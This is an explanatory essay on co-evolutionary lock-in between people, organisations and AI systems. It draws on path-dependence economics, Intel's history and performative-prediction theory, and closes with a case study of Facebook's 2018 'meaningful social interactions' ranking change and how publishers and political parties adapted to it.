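# Co-evolutionary lock-in between people, organisations and AI systems: how it forms, how to detect it and how to avoid it

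## What co-evolutionary lock-in is and where the idea comes from

A social media platform may learn from its own research that its ranking of posts harms some users, and still keep that ranking. Changing it would cost the platform advertising revenue, and people who post for a living have built their work around it, while users have formed habits around it. Facebook's engagement ranking is the best-known possible example of this kind of lock-in.

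Co-evolutionary lock-in is a state in which an AI system and the people or organisations around it have adapted to each other so much that neither side can drop a harmful behaviour alone without heavy loss. Lock-in means that a state persists, even when a better one exists, because those in it cannot or will not bear the losses of leaving. Co-evolution means that two parties keep changing in response to each other. Economists developed the theory of lock-in in the 1980s, and most of their reasoning also applies to AI.

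### Path dependence and increasing returns

The theory starts from path dependence, which means that present options depend on earlier events and choices, including small or accidental ones. Path dependence usually comes from increasing returns, where an option becomes more beneficial as more people use it or as they use it for longer. The economic-history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* uses railway track as an example. A track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it.

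Increasing returns gave economists trouble because they leave open which firm will come to dominate a market. Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". According to the Santa Fe Institute's biographical page *W. Brian Arthur*, the economist dealt with this problem in the 1980s by treating the growth of a market as a process that random events can steer.

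Consider an example with invented numbers. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users value A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half do the reverse. Each earlier user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for the next one. At first everybody chooses by their own taste, so chance decides which technology is slightly ahead. But once A is more than 40 users ahead, those extra users add more than 4 points to its value, which outweighs the 4-point preference of people who favour B. From then on every newcomer picks A, and its lead keeps growing.

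Suppose a government pays newcomers 3 points to choose B. If A leads by 50, newcomers with a taste for B will choose it, because B gives them 13 points and A gives them 11 (leaving out the popularity that both technologies share). If A leads by 100, A gives them 16 points, so they still choose A despite the payment. If the 3 points came from a real improvement in B instead, users would be better off by 3 points on average if everyone used B than if everyone used A, but newcomers would still choose A when it led by 100.

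In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) drew general conclusions from a simple model of competing technologies. The result can be inefficient even when every chooser is perfectly rational. Market shares can lock in, and standard policy measures, such as the payment above, do not always shift them. Nobody can predict the final shares from supply and demand alone, and small historical events do not always average out.

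The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars would jam less often. Remington's mechanics had nearly completed the layout by the end of 1873. The machine sold badly, and the United States had little more than 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Rivals then introduced typewriters without typebars, which didn't need the QWERTY layout. Some of these had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

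David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was designed for the Remington keyboard. Typists could use what they had memorised only on a machine with the same layout. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more valuable, and each newly trained typist gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper. So manufacturers adapted to the typists, and makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

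David relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who retrained on the later Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Economists still dispute whether Dvorak is better and how common real lock-in is. David called his story "simply illustrative" and left open how much of the world works this way. Still, it clearly shows how two groups can keep each other from changing. Typists who learned another layout would have found few machines that used it, so a manufacturer who sold one would have found few typists trained on it. But the layout stayed the same after the 1890s, because once the two groups had adjusted to each other, neither had much reason to change.

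### Intel and the personal computer

Robert Burgelman, a professor of management at Stanford, introduced the term "coevolutionary lock-in" in 2002, in a study of the chip maker Intel from 1987 to 1998 under its chief executive Andy Grove. Before Grove, Intel's strategy had come out of an internal ecology in which projects from different parts of the company competed for support. Grove instead set one direction from the top, processors for personal computers, and made the company follow it with extreme focus. This was extraordinarily successful, but it also tied Intel's strategy-making more and more closely to its existing market.

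In *Entre dirigisme et décentralisation*, from a talk in Paris, Burgelman (2006) described how this happened. Computer makers had long insisted on a second supplier, so Intel had to share its designs with competitors such as AMD. With the 386 processor, Intel was far enough ahead to stop sharing, and it became the only source of that processor for makers of IBM-type machines. Intel now had more power over its customers, but it also depended on them. A factory for the next generation of chips cost about $2 billion, and the return on it depended on computer makers who did not want those chips at first, including IBM and Compaq, which told Intel, in effect, "next year, perhaps".

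Intel bypassed them, first by advertising directly to the public with the "Intel Inside" campaign, which cost roughly another $500 million. It then began to make the chips for the motherboard as well, so that a smaller firm such as Gateway could put a nearly finished computer in a box and sell it. Each step solved the immediate problem and sank more money into the personal computer. Burgelman concluded that dominating a market makes a company dependent on it. He regarded this as a rational source of inertia, separate from the more familiar tendency of companies to keep doing what the market first rewarded them for.

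Burgelman also followed four attempts to develop new businesses inside Intel and found the same inertia, because a strategy process built around the existing market left too little room for projects that began outside it. He described similar examples in the Paris talk, though he did not say whether they were among the four cases. Frank Gill had built up a communications business at Intel but could not win enough backing for it, and Grove wondered why he was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on videoconferencing software that nobody wanted. Some years later Gill's successor, Mark Christensen, won Grove over by saying that big processors need big pipes, which presented the communications business as a help to Intel's existing one.

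Intel's lock-in was strong but not absolute. In the late 1990s, computers began to sell at half the usual price of about $2,000, and Intel had no suitable processor for them. Grove, the chief executive, told his managers that they had a phobia of the low end, and within six months the company brought out a cheaper chip, the Celeron. Intel is only one case, and Burgelman knew Grove well enough to teach a course with him, which gave Burgelman unusual access but may have made him less detached. Burgelman (2008), in *Strategic Consequences of Co-evolutionary Lock-In*, presented the finding as a company-level complement to more general ideas about path dependence. His 2010 chapter of the same title tied it to Arthur's work on increasing returns.

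The Intel study is mainly about damage to the company's own ability to change. Around the same time, Gregory Unruh applied very similar reasoning to a case where the damage falls on everybody. He argued that industrial economies had locked themselves into fossil fuels through the co-evolution of technologies and institutions, and called the result carbon lock-in. Power stations and roads grew together with the regulators that oversee them and the habits of people who drive to work. Cleaner technologies then spread slowly, even where they would pay for themselves, because they have to displace the whole arrangement and not just a type of engine. Carbon lock-in, like many of the worries about AI systems, involves an externality, which is a harm to people outside an arrangement that benefits its participants.

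### People and AI systems that change each other

In none of these cases does the technology change by itself. Engineers redesign a processor or a power station when they decide to. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, describe something different. They define human-AI coevolution as "a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other", and they concentrate on recommenders, the systems that suggest posts, products or routes. The process is a loop:

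1. Users make choices on a platform, and the platform records them.
2. The developer trains the recommender on those records.
3. The trained recommender makes new suggestions, which influence what users choose next.
4. Those choices go into the next round of training.

Librarians and television advertisements influenced people's choices long before recommenders did, as Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge. They list five features of this influence that recommenders have magnified: pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity. Speed and traceability matter most for lock-in. A developer can retrain a recommender with little or no human oversight, so the recommender may adjust many times while a person is still forming a habit. The platform also records its suggestions and the choices that followed, so each adjustment can start from detailed data on how users responded to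 the last one. A recommender can therefore change as its users form habits, unlike a QWERTY keyboard, whose layout stayed the same as typists learned it.

Retraining also makes the loop hard to study. Once the system has influenced the choices it learns from, the records no longer show what users would have chosen without it. Outside researchers have even less information. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that the available data typically show what users chose but not what the system had just recommended, and that nobody outside the platforms knows how often they retrain their systems. Only a handful of studies examine the loop itself, and these rely heavily on mathematical models and simulations.

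One of them, by Ensign and colleagues, concerns software that predicts where crime will happen. In their simulation, a police force sends officers each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers' reports of crime they find there are added to the data, which leads the software to send still more officers to the same districts. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime bears little resemblance to the historical one. Navigation apps have produced a loop on real streets, where drivers' choices changed the travel times that shaped the apps' next suggestions. In 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways.

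A harmful loop becomes lock-in only when it is hard to leave, which is the element that Arthur, David and Burgelman studied. The simulated policing loop lacks this element. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that lowers the software's chance of sending officers to a district as reports of discovered crime from that district come in. A developer could make that change alone, and nothing in the simulation makes it hard to do. Pedreschi and colleagues also hold that co-evolution between people and AI can go well, given other objectives and other owners.

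### A working definition

The combined concept is young, and its parts come from separate literatures. The theory of increasing returns comes from economics, the term "coevolutionary lock-in" from research on company strategy, and the account of the training loop from computer science and the study of complex systems. Evidence for one part is therefore not evidence for the whole: data that show a feedback loop on some platform do not show what it would cost to stop it. A system is in co-evolutionary lock-in when four conditions hold together:

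1. The AI system and the people or organisations around it have adapted to each other.
2. The behaviour they sustain does harm, either to some of them or to outsiders.
3. A better joint state is available, in which the harm is smaller and both sides can still get what they reasonably need.
4. Each side loses heavily if it moves there alone.

On the platform from the opening paragraph, the developer has tuned the ranking to engagement (measured user activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent), and creators have learned to make what the ranking rewards. If the developer changes the ranking while creators and users keep their habits, activity and revenue fall. If a creator changes style under the same ranking, they lose their audience. The developer and creators might both do well enough under a different ranking once everybody had adjusted to it, but the existence of such a ranking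 has to be shown, and it is easy to assume without checking.

Each condition excludes something that people often call lock-in. A firm that cannot stop using a decades-old accounting program depends on its supplier, but the program never adapted to the firm, so there is no co-evolution. Two parties that have adapted to each other and do no harm have specialised. If every alternative is at least as bad, the arrangement is an unhappy compromise. A company that could easily change its system but keeps it for the profit has made a choice, and is responsible for it as for any other.

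The "AI side" means the model together with its training data, its objective and the developer who maintains it. The term does not imply that the model has wishes or interests. When the AI side loses by changing, the developer loses money or customers, and the model's predictions may get worse for a time because its data came from people who had adjusted to the old behaviour. The AI side can also adapt without anybody intending it. For example, retraining a recommender every week on fresh clicks makes it increasingly dependent on its users' habits, even if the developer never chose that.

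## How mutual dependence builds until neither side can move alone

Few systems are locked in from the start. The people who make the first choices can usually reverse them easily, but reversal gets harder as others adjust to those choices. In *Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) divided this process into three phases: preformation, formation and lock-in. These management researchers wanted to explain how a single organisation loses its flexibility, whereas Arthur and David had written about whole markets. The phases also suit an AI system and the people around it, but both sides change, so one has to follow them at the same time.

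### From open choice to lock-in

In the preformation phase the choice is still open. For example, the developer of a new video platform needs a ranking objective, the quantity the system maximises when it orders content. The developer might pick engagement because clicks and viewing time are easy to count. Nobody's income depends on that choice yet, so the developer could replace it within weeks. Company routines and culture already influence the decision, as Sydow and colleagues stress, but they don't settle it.

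Arthur's model starts from small random events. Sydow and colleagues find this too narrow for organisations, where the first step may be large and deliberate. In the contest between video cassette formats, for example, Matsushita secured films for VHS through an agreement with major Hollywood studios, which proved the crucial step in defeating Sony's rival format. A deliberate step can still belong to the open phase if nobody can foresee its consequences.

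The formation phase begins when the choice starts to reinforce itself. Sydow and colleagues describe four mechanisms, and the imaginary platform could have all of them. Coordination effects arise because a shared rule is more useful when more people follow it. Once advertisers, engineers and creators all count viewing time, they can plan and bargain in the same unit. Complementarity effects arise when two practices are worth more together than apart, such as a ranking that lengthens viewing and an advertising business that sells viewing time. Learning effects come from repetition. Creators find out which opening seconds keep people watching, while the developer collects more data on viewing and can predict it better. The fourth mechanism is adaptive expectations, in which people act on what they expect others to do. A newcomer who expects everybody else to make provocative videos makes them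 too.

The table shows six things on the imaginary platform in each phase. Data, metrics and revenue belong mainly to the AI side, skills and habits belong mainly to the people around it, and both sides have rules.

| | Open choice | Self-reinforcement | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Few records of any kind | A growing record of what holds attention | Years of behaviour that the ranking has influenced, and little else |
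| Metrics | One provisional measure among several | Teams compare their work by engagement | Targets and bonuses depend on engagement |
| Revenue | Investors' money | Advertisers begin to pay for attention | Most income depends on attention |
| Skills | Creators bring styles from elsewhere | Creators learn what the ranking rewards | Creators' staff and equipment suit that style |
| Habits | Users try the platform out | Users return for a certain kind of video | Users leave if they don't find it |
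| Rules | Hardly any | Advertisers and the platform agree on standard measures | Contracts and procedures assume those measures |

By the third phase the returns may have stopped growing, but Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) argue in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* that the pattern persists because other practices have adapted to it. They cite a case study by Blagoev and Schreyögg of an organisation with extremely long working hours. Its recruiting, project prices and internal meeting times had all come to depend on those hours, so shortening the working day would have meant changing the prices too. An engineer who replaces an established platform's ranking objective could similarly find that its advertising contracts depend on the old one.

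A chief executive may not be able to end this mutual dependence with an order. In a computer simulation by Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau, formal authority held self-reinforcing processes back at first but lost its influence over time. Real companies can resist these processes more successfully, as Intel did with its Celeron chip. Sydow and colleagues accordingly treat lock-in inside organisations as a matter of degree, with some room for variation. But a chief executive can give orders only to employees, not to a platform's creators and users.

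Most of the evidence for the three phases comes from case histories that researchers reconstructed afterwards. Researchers who start with a company that got stuck will probably find an open beginning and a narrowing middle, and may overlook companies that began similarly but never got stuck. Sydow and colleagues regard path dependence as the exception. Some critics object that the theory leaves too little room for people to shape events deliberately. Sydow and colleagues reply that people act in every phase, and that a lock-in would fade if they stopped sustaining it. This is true of AI systems too. For example, an engagement ranking lasts only while engineers keep retraining it and creators keep supplying it with content.

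### A game between a platform and its creators

The phases give the order of events but not how much dependence makes a system hard to change. A small game with invented numbers can help show this. A platform ranks posts either by engagement (E) or by some measure of quality (Q), and creators make content suited to one or the other. Each cell shows the platform's yearly payoff, then the creators'.

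| | Creators make E content | Creators make Q content |
|---|---|---|
| Platform ranks by E | 10, 10 | 7, 4 |
| Platform ranks by Q | 6, 5 | 11, 11 |

Suppose both sides are at E. If the platform changes alone, its payoff falls from 10 to 6, and if the creators change alone, theirs falls from 10 to 4. So both stay, although each would get 11 if both were at Q. Both being at Q is also stable, since the platform's payoff would fall from 11 to 7 if it changed alone, and the creators' would fall from 11 to 5 if they did. Game theorists call each of these states a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing alone. The payoffs don't determine which state the players end up in, so an early choice can decide it.

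Creators don't all switch at once. Let p be the share who have switched to Q content, and let the platform's payoff be the average over all creators. Ranking by E then gives the platform 10 − 3p, and ranking by Q gives it 6 + 5p. The second is larger only when p > 1/2, so the platform gains from switching only if more than half of the creators have already switched.

The creators have the same problem in reverse. Suppose a creator is choosing a style for the coming year and thinks the platform will rank by Q with probability q. E content yields 10 − 5q on average and Q content yields 4 + 7q, so Q content is the better choice only if q is above one half. The platform is therefore waiting for most creators to switch, while each creator waits until they think the platform is more likely than not to switch. An announcement by the platform would help only if creators believed it. Sydow and colleagues,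 following Arthur, similarly argue that people in organisations are readier to adopt a new rule the more certain they are that others prefer it.

Nothing in the game has changed over time yet. Now suppose that each year at E takes 1 point off what the platform would get by moving alone, because its data, contracts and staff become better suited to engagement. After t years, that payoff is 6 − t. The platform now gains from switching only if the share of creators who have switched is above

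(4 + t) / (8 + t).

This is 50% at the start, 67% after four years and 75% after eight. After six years, a platform that moved alone would earn nothing. The payoffs of the two matched states are still 10 and 11, so quality ranking is as good an arrangement as before, but it has become harder to reach.

Even a platform that was sure creators would follow could refuse to switch. If switching leads to one mismatched year, after which all the creators have moved to Q, the platform earns 6 − t instead of 10 in that year, a loss of 4 + t. In every later year it earns 1 point more than it would have at E, so it needs 4 + t later years to recover the loss. A manager who looks five years ahead, counting the mismatched year, would just break even by switching at once, with a loss of 4 and four yearly gains of 1. After one year at E, the loss would be 5 and the same manager would refuse. A manager with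 a ten-year horizon would start refusing five years later. If the creators took two years to follow instead of one, the loss and the time needed to recover it would both double.

These results depend heavily on how much better the alternative is. If both sides got 14 at Q instead of 11, the platform would recover its loss in one good year if it switched at the start, and in three if it switched after eight years at E, so a five-year manager would still agree to the later switch. In this game, modest improvements are the most likely to be locked out, and an organisation can always put these off for another year without any single delay looking like a serious mistake.

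Without the yearly point, the payback time would stay at four years, and the platform would have an ordinary switching cost. Sydow and colleagues make the same distinction between path dependence and a set of resources that merely fit together well. Without self-reinforcement, switching may be difficult, but it doesn't keep getting harder.

### How retraining can settle in a worse state

The game assumes that the AI side adapts. Research on performative prediction examines one way it does. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

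Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can in principle still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell the argument in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. It requires only that the outcome respond to the forecast without sudden jumps, because at least one forecast then equals the outcome it causes.

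Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning, where a developer can look for such a point by retraining. Their framework has four parts:

- A model with parameters θ produces the data distribution D(θ) once the developer deploys it.
- Retraining means choosing the parameters with the smallest error on the data that the previous model produced, and then doing the same again.
- A model is performatively stable if it has the smallest error on the data that it produces itself. Retraining then returns the same model.
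- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error on the data which that other model would produce.

An invented example shows how a stable prediction can differ from the optimal one. Without promotion, users respond to 20% of provocative posts. The platform gives posts more prominence when its model predicts a higher response rate, and this adds half the predicted rate to the original 20%. A prediction of 30% would therefore lead to an actual rate of 20 + 15 = 35%.

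Suppose the first model predicts zero. The platform observes a response rate of 20% and retrains, so the next model predicts 20%, which raises the actual rate to 30%. Further retraining raises it to 35% and then 37.5%, approaching 40%. A prediction of 40% leads to an actual rate of 20 + 20 = 40%, so the model is now accurate. The response rate has also doubled, although nobody decided to double it. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen the model improve with every round.

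Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles like this if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't react too strongly to the model. Smooth and strongly convex roughly means that the error's slope changes without sudden jumps and the error curves upwards around a single lowest point. They write ε for the strength of the data's reaction, β for how quickly the slope of the error can change and γ for how sharply the error curves. Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, γ/β equals 1. In the example ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round.

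Retraining can end at an extreme or never settle. If promotion added the whole predicted rate instead of half, ε would be 1 and the response rate would climb by 20 points a round until it reached 100%. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome always contradicts the prediction, so the model flips between 0 and 1 forever. For weaker reactions, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, reports that retraining can reach a stable point for neural networks as well, and that a modified version of retraining can prevent large jumps on the way there.

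But a stable point is not necessarily a good one. If a response counts as 1 and no response as 0, the model's average squared error at the stable point of 40% is 0.24. A model that always predicted zero would be wrong about the rate, but its error would be only 0.20, because the actual rate would fall back to 20% and users would behave more predictably.

The developer would have trouble discovering this from the available data. Suppose the platform's current model predicts 40% and an engineer proposes one that predicts 30%. On the existing data the new model's error is 0.25, which is worse than the current 0.24, so an ordinary test would reject it. If the platform deployed it anyway, the response rate would fall to 35% and the error to 0.23. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. The developer can check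 that a model is stable using only the data collected while it is in use, but to check that it is optimal they would need to know how people would behave under every other model.

The gap between the stable and the optimal model is small if people react only weakly to predictions, and Perdomo and colleagues derived an upper limit on it. In the example, this limit is 50 percentage points, too large to be reassuring, and the actual gap is 40. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that if people react more strongly, retraining can even lead to the worst possible point. If promotion added 60% of the predicted rate instead of half, the model would settle at 50%, where its error of 0.25 is larger than at any other prediction.

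"Optimal" in this theory refers only to prediction error, and what is optimal for the developer may be bad for users. If the base rate is 30% and promotion again adds half of the predicted rate, retraining would settle at 60% with an error of 0.24. Predicting 100% instead would push the actual rate up to 80% and cut the error to 0.20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish such steering, which moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, from learning, which improves predictions of people as they are.

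An accurate recommender can also do harm by making users' interests degenerate. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a mathematical study by Jiang and colleagues in which a perfectly accurate recommender did so quickly. Adding randomness to users' choices and enlarging the pool of items slowed the process.

The original example is not path dependent, because the process ends at the same rate wherever it starts. If the first model predicted 100%, the actual rate would be 70%, then 55%, then 47.5%, and would eventually settle at the same 40%. When Perdomo and colleagues' conditions for convergence hold, there is only one stable point. But those conditions may not hold, and Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that in general there can be several stable points.

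A simple promotion rule can produce more than one stable point. Suppose the platform promotes provocative posts only when the predicted response rate is at least 50%, and users respond to 20% of these posts without promotion and 70% with it. If a model's initial prediction is below 50%, the posts are not promoted and the prediction settles at 20%. If it starts at 60%, perhaps because of one week of unusually high response in the early data, the posts are promoted and the prediction settles at 70%. Both predictions are then accurate, and a small historical event has determined which one the model reaches, as in Arthur's markets.

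The theorems are solid, but they give little information about how strongly real people react. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data but had to simulate how applicants would respond to the model. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes measuring such reactions by how much creators' content or viewers' consumption would change under the different predictions a platform could make. Applying this measure to creators would help connect the retraining model with the game, because creators who adapt strongly to one ranking probably have more to lose when the platform changes it.

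### What the two models leave out

In basic performative prediction, people react to each model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain. At the stable point of 40%, a developer could therefore set the prediction to zero and see the response rate return to 20% in the next round. If ordinary retraining then resumed, the rate would climb back towards 40%, so the developer would have to change the procedure as well as the model. The basic theory can explain how a system gets into a bad state and why the problem doesn't show in its data, but not why that state would be hard to leave.

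Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added memory by letting people's behaviour depend on their previous behaviour as well as on the current model. In one version, each new distribution is a mixture of the old one and the response to the latest model. Suppose half the old behaviour carries over each round. When the developer sets the prediction to zero, the response rate now falls from 40% to 30%, then to 25% and 22.5%. The model's error rises from 0.24 to 0.30 in the first round, falls to 0.25 in the second, and drops below its starting value only in the third, at 0.225. A team that judged the change after one or two rounds would reverse it. This resembles the mismatched year in the game, except that the loss comes from users' habits.

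Some groups also react later than others. In another version of the model by Brown and colleagues, one group responds to the current model, the next group to the previous model, and so on. On a video platform, professional creators with detailed statistics might adapt within days and hobbyists only months later. Data from the weeks after a change would mix creators who had adjusted with those who hadn't. Brown and colleagues suggest that a developer may save retraining effort by waiting until every group has caught up. They also show that memory can stop retraining from settling, even when people react weakly enough that it would settle without memory.

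Even this version assumes that people respond to history in a regular way. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops that assumption and lets the data depend in any way on the whole sequence of past models. This is closer to real life, where a creator may distrust a new ranking because of how the platform handled the last two. However, the theory still covers only prediction and does not include contracts or wages.

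The game has the opposite weakness because it includes money but no learning. The yearly loss of one point represents everything the AI side accumulates, but the real loss may not grow steadily. It might level off once the data and contracts are fully adapted, or jump when a large advertiser signs. The creators' payoffs also stay fixed, though real creators would probably lose more by moving after years of practice in one style. They would then want a change to be more probable before they moved.

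The game assigns no payoffs to users or to anyone outside the platform, so a ranking could harm these people badly without changing any number in the table. This could happen even if the platform and its creators both earned more at E than at Q, in which case neither would want to leave E. The game also has only one platform, so no competitor can take its users during the mismatched year. Neither model includes the spread of beliefs from person to person through a society.

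Both players in the game also know that Q is worth 11. A real platform that has always ranked by engagement has never observed Q's value, and its records come from people who adapted to engagement ranking. A brief trial of quality ranking would mostly measure the mismatch, because creators would still be making the old content and users would still be looking for it. To find out what Q is worth, the platform would have to keep quality ranking in place until creators and users adjusted, so it would take much of the losses from switching before it knew whether the switch was worthwhile.

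## Facebook's engagement ranking from 2017 to 2026

In January 2018 Facebook changed the ranking objective of its News Feed, the personalised scroll of posts where its users spent most of their time. Publishers and political parties then changed what they posted. Outsiders can follow both changes in unusual detail, because the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents in 2021 and lawyers put more of them before juries in 2026. (The company took the name Meta in between.)

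### Facebook adapts to its users

Facebook made the first change, in response to its users' behaviour. During 2017 people commented, liked and reshared less, and for years they had been writing fewer original posts. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company feared people might eventually leave. Its teams never found out why activity had fallen, though they suspected that professional video was part of the problem.

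Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). He wrote that Facebook already counted reactions, comments and shares, but would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. This would leave less room for posts from Pages, the accounts that publishers and businesses use. The loss could be greatest for Pages whose posts drew few comments and would be smaller for those that started conversations. Mosseri said Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, but anyone who ran a Page could still work out from the announcement what kind of post to make.

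Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people. Internally, staff also described the change as a way to reverse the fall in comments. The two aims were compatible, and one employee linked them in a training video by saying that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

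### How the new metric scored a post

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz reported for CNN in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff put the first version together in little more than a month at the end of 2017. They based the weights partly on a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. The weights also reflected predictions of how many more posts people would write after receiving feedback, based on experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments.

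The main weights for the first half of 2018 were:

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for a reaction emoji, or for a reshare without added text
- 30 points for a "significant" comment, message or reshare, which usually meant one with at least five different words.

Suppose one post gets 100 likes and 2 long comments, which gives it a score of 100 + 60 = 160. A second post gets 20 likes and 10 long comments, which gives it 20 + 300 = 320. The second post scores twice as high, although it drew only 30 responses and the first drew 102. The score did not depend on what people wrote, so ten furious long comments earned the same 300 points as ten kind ones.

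Facebook also multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, for example 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If only strangers had responded to the second post, its score would drop to 96. But a long comment from a stranger would still be worth 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends if friends' likes counted in full.

The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests from August 2018, comments fell more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. Reports differ on how the change affected the time people spent on Facebook. According to Hagey and Horwitz, time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites an internal research note from November 2019 that credits MSI with increases in revenue and in the time people spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018. Both could be right, since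 the decline was across the whole platform and the increase was in the feed alone.

### Publishers and parties adapt to Facebook

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive content was now going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people attacked BuzzFeed for publishing the list or argued with each other about race. The comments alone were worth 480,000 points, if all of them were long enough and Facebook applied no discount for strangers. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals had trouble competing. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

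BuzzFeed depended heavily on traffic from Facebook, so Peretti had an interest in complaining. But a Facebook analyst investigated that November and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks. The same was true in a sample of 13 other popular publishers and domains. The analyst warned that some publishers would do the right thing, while others would maximise profit at the expense of their audience.

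It is less clear how much traffic publishers lost. BuzzFeed's fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, and Topix, a site known for local forums, lost 53%. *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) compared Facebook's referrals to 136 news sites with Twitter's and found no measurable effect from the January change. However, its data end in March 2018, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of nearly a fifth. The paper did find a drop of about 14% after Facebook demoted engagement bait in December 2017, though the statistical evidence for it is weak. Sites that were good at attracting visitors from search engines seem to have recovered from that drop sooner, which suggests that some publishers adapt to a new ranking faster than others.

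Political parties described the same pressure to two Facebook researchers, who reported it in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the ranking change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid these but felt "trapped in an inescapable cycle of negative campaigning". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

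If one political party had stopped posting attacks, its rivals would have continued. The game between a platform and its creators leaves out this problem. According to the parties, engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had already fallen dramatically. A party that returned to such posts while the others kept attacking would have lost reach to them. An agreement between all the parties would have removed that disadvantage, but each would still have been tempted to break it.

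The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that campaigns negatively has good reason to blame Facebook. Kevin Reuning and his co-authors instead measured engagement with local party pages in the United States from 2016 to 2021. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with Republican pages had risen markedly on Facebook by the autumn of 2018, but not on Twitter. The researchers thought it possible that the ranking change had doubled the shares of local Republican posts relative to Democratic ones, but they couldn't establish the cause without seeing the algorithm. Meta called this "implausible", saying that MSI had reduced the amount of public content and that the rise coincided with a divisive election. The study measured how people responded to the pages, not whether the parties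 had changed their tone.

### The fixes that staff proposed

Facebook's staff noticed problems within months. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Staff also recorded benefits, because posts from close friends and relatives were more trustworthy and meant more to users. They traced much of the damage to reshares. Misinformation and violent content were far more common among reshared posts than elsewhere, and the new ranking favoured posts people were likely to reshare.

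In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on "downstream MSI", a component that raised a post in a user's feed if Facebook predicted that people further down the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Facebook predicts that a user's own response to a friend's holiday photo will be worth 2 points, and their response to an angry political post 1 point. On those scores alone, the photo ranks higher. But if the political post would earn another 3 points among people who see it after the user reshares it, and the photo would earn none, downstream MSI puts the political post ahead by 4 points to 2, even though the user is less likely to respond to it.

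In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook weakened this component for posts on civic matters and health. The company made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend it to other subjects. In a memo that April, she told colleagues that he didn't think they "could go broad". He was open to testing the idea, but they wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

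The proposal probably could not have met this condition. Downstream MSI existed to produce comments and reshares, so removing it would almost certainly have reduced the MSI total. Like the engineer in the retraining example, Stepanov's team had to justify a new ranking by the number that the old ranking maximised, so the test favoured the existing system.

Facebook could adjust its ranking objective, even country by country, and was more willing to do so when MSI hurt its own usage figures. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android app users in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more recommended video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

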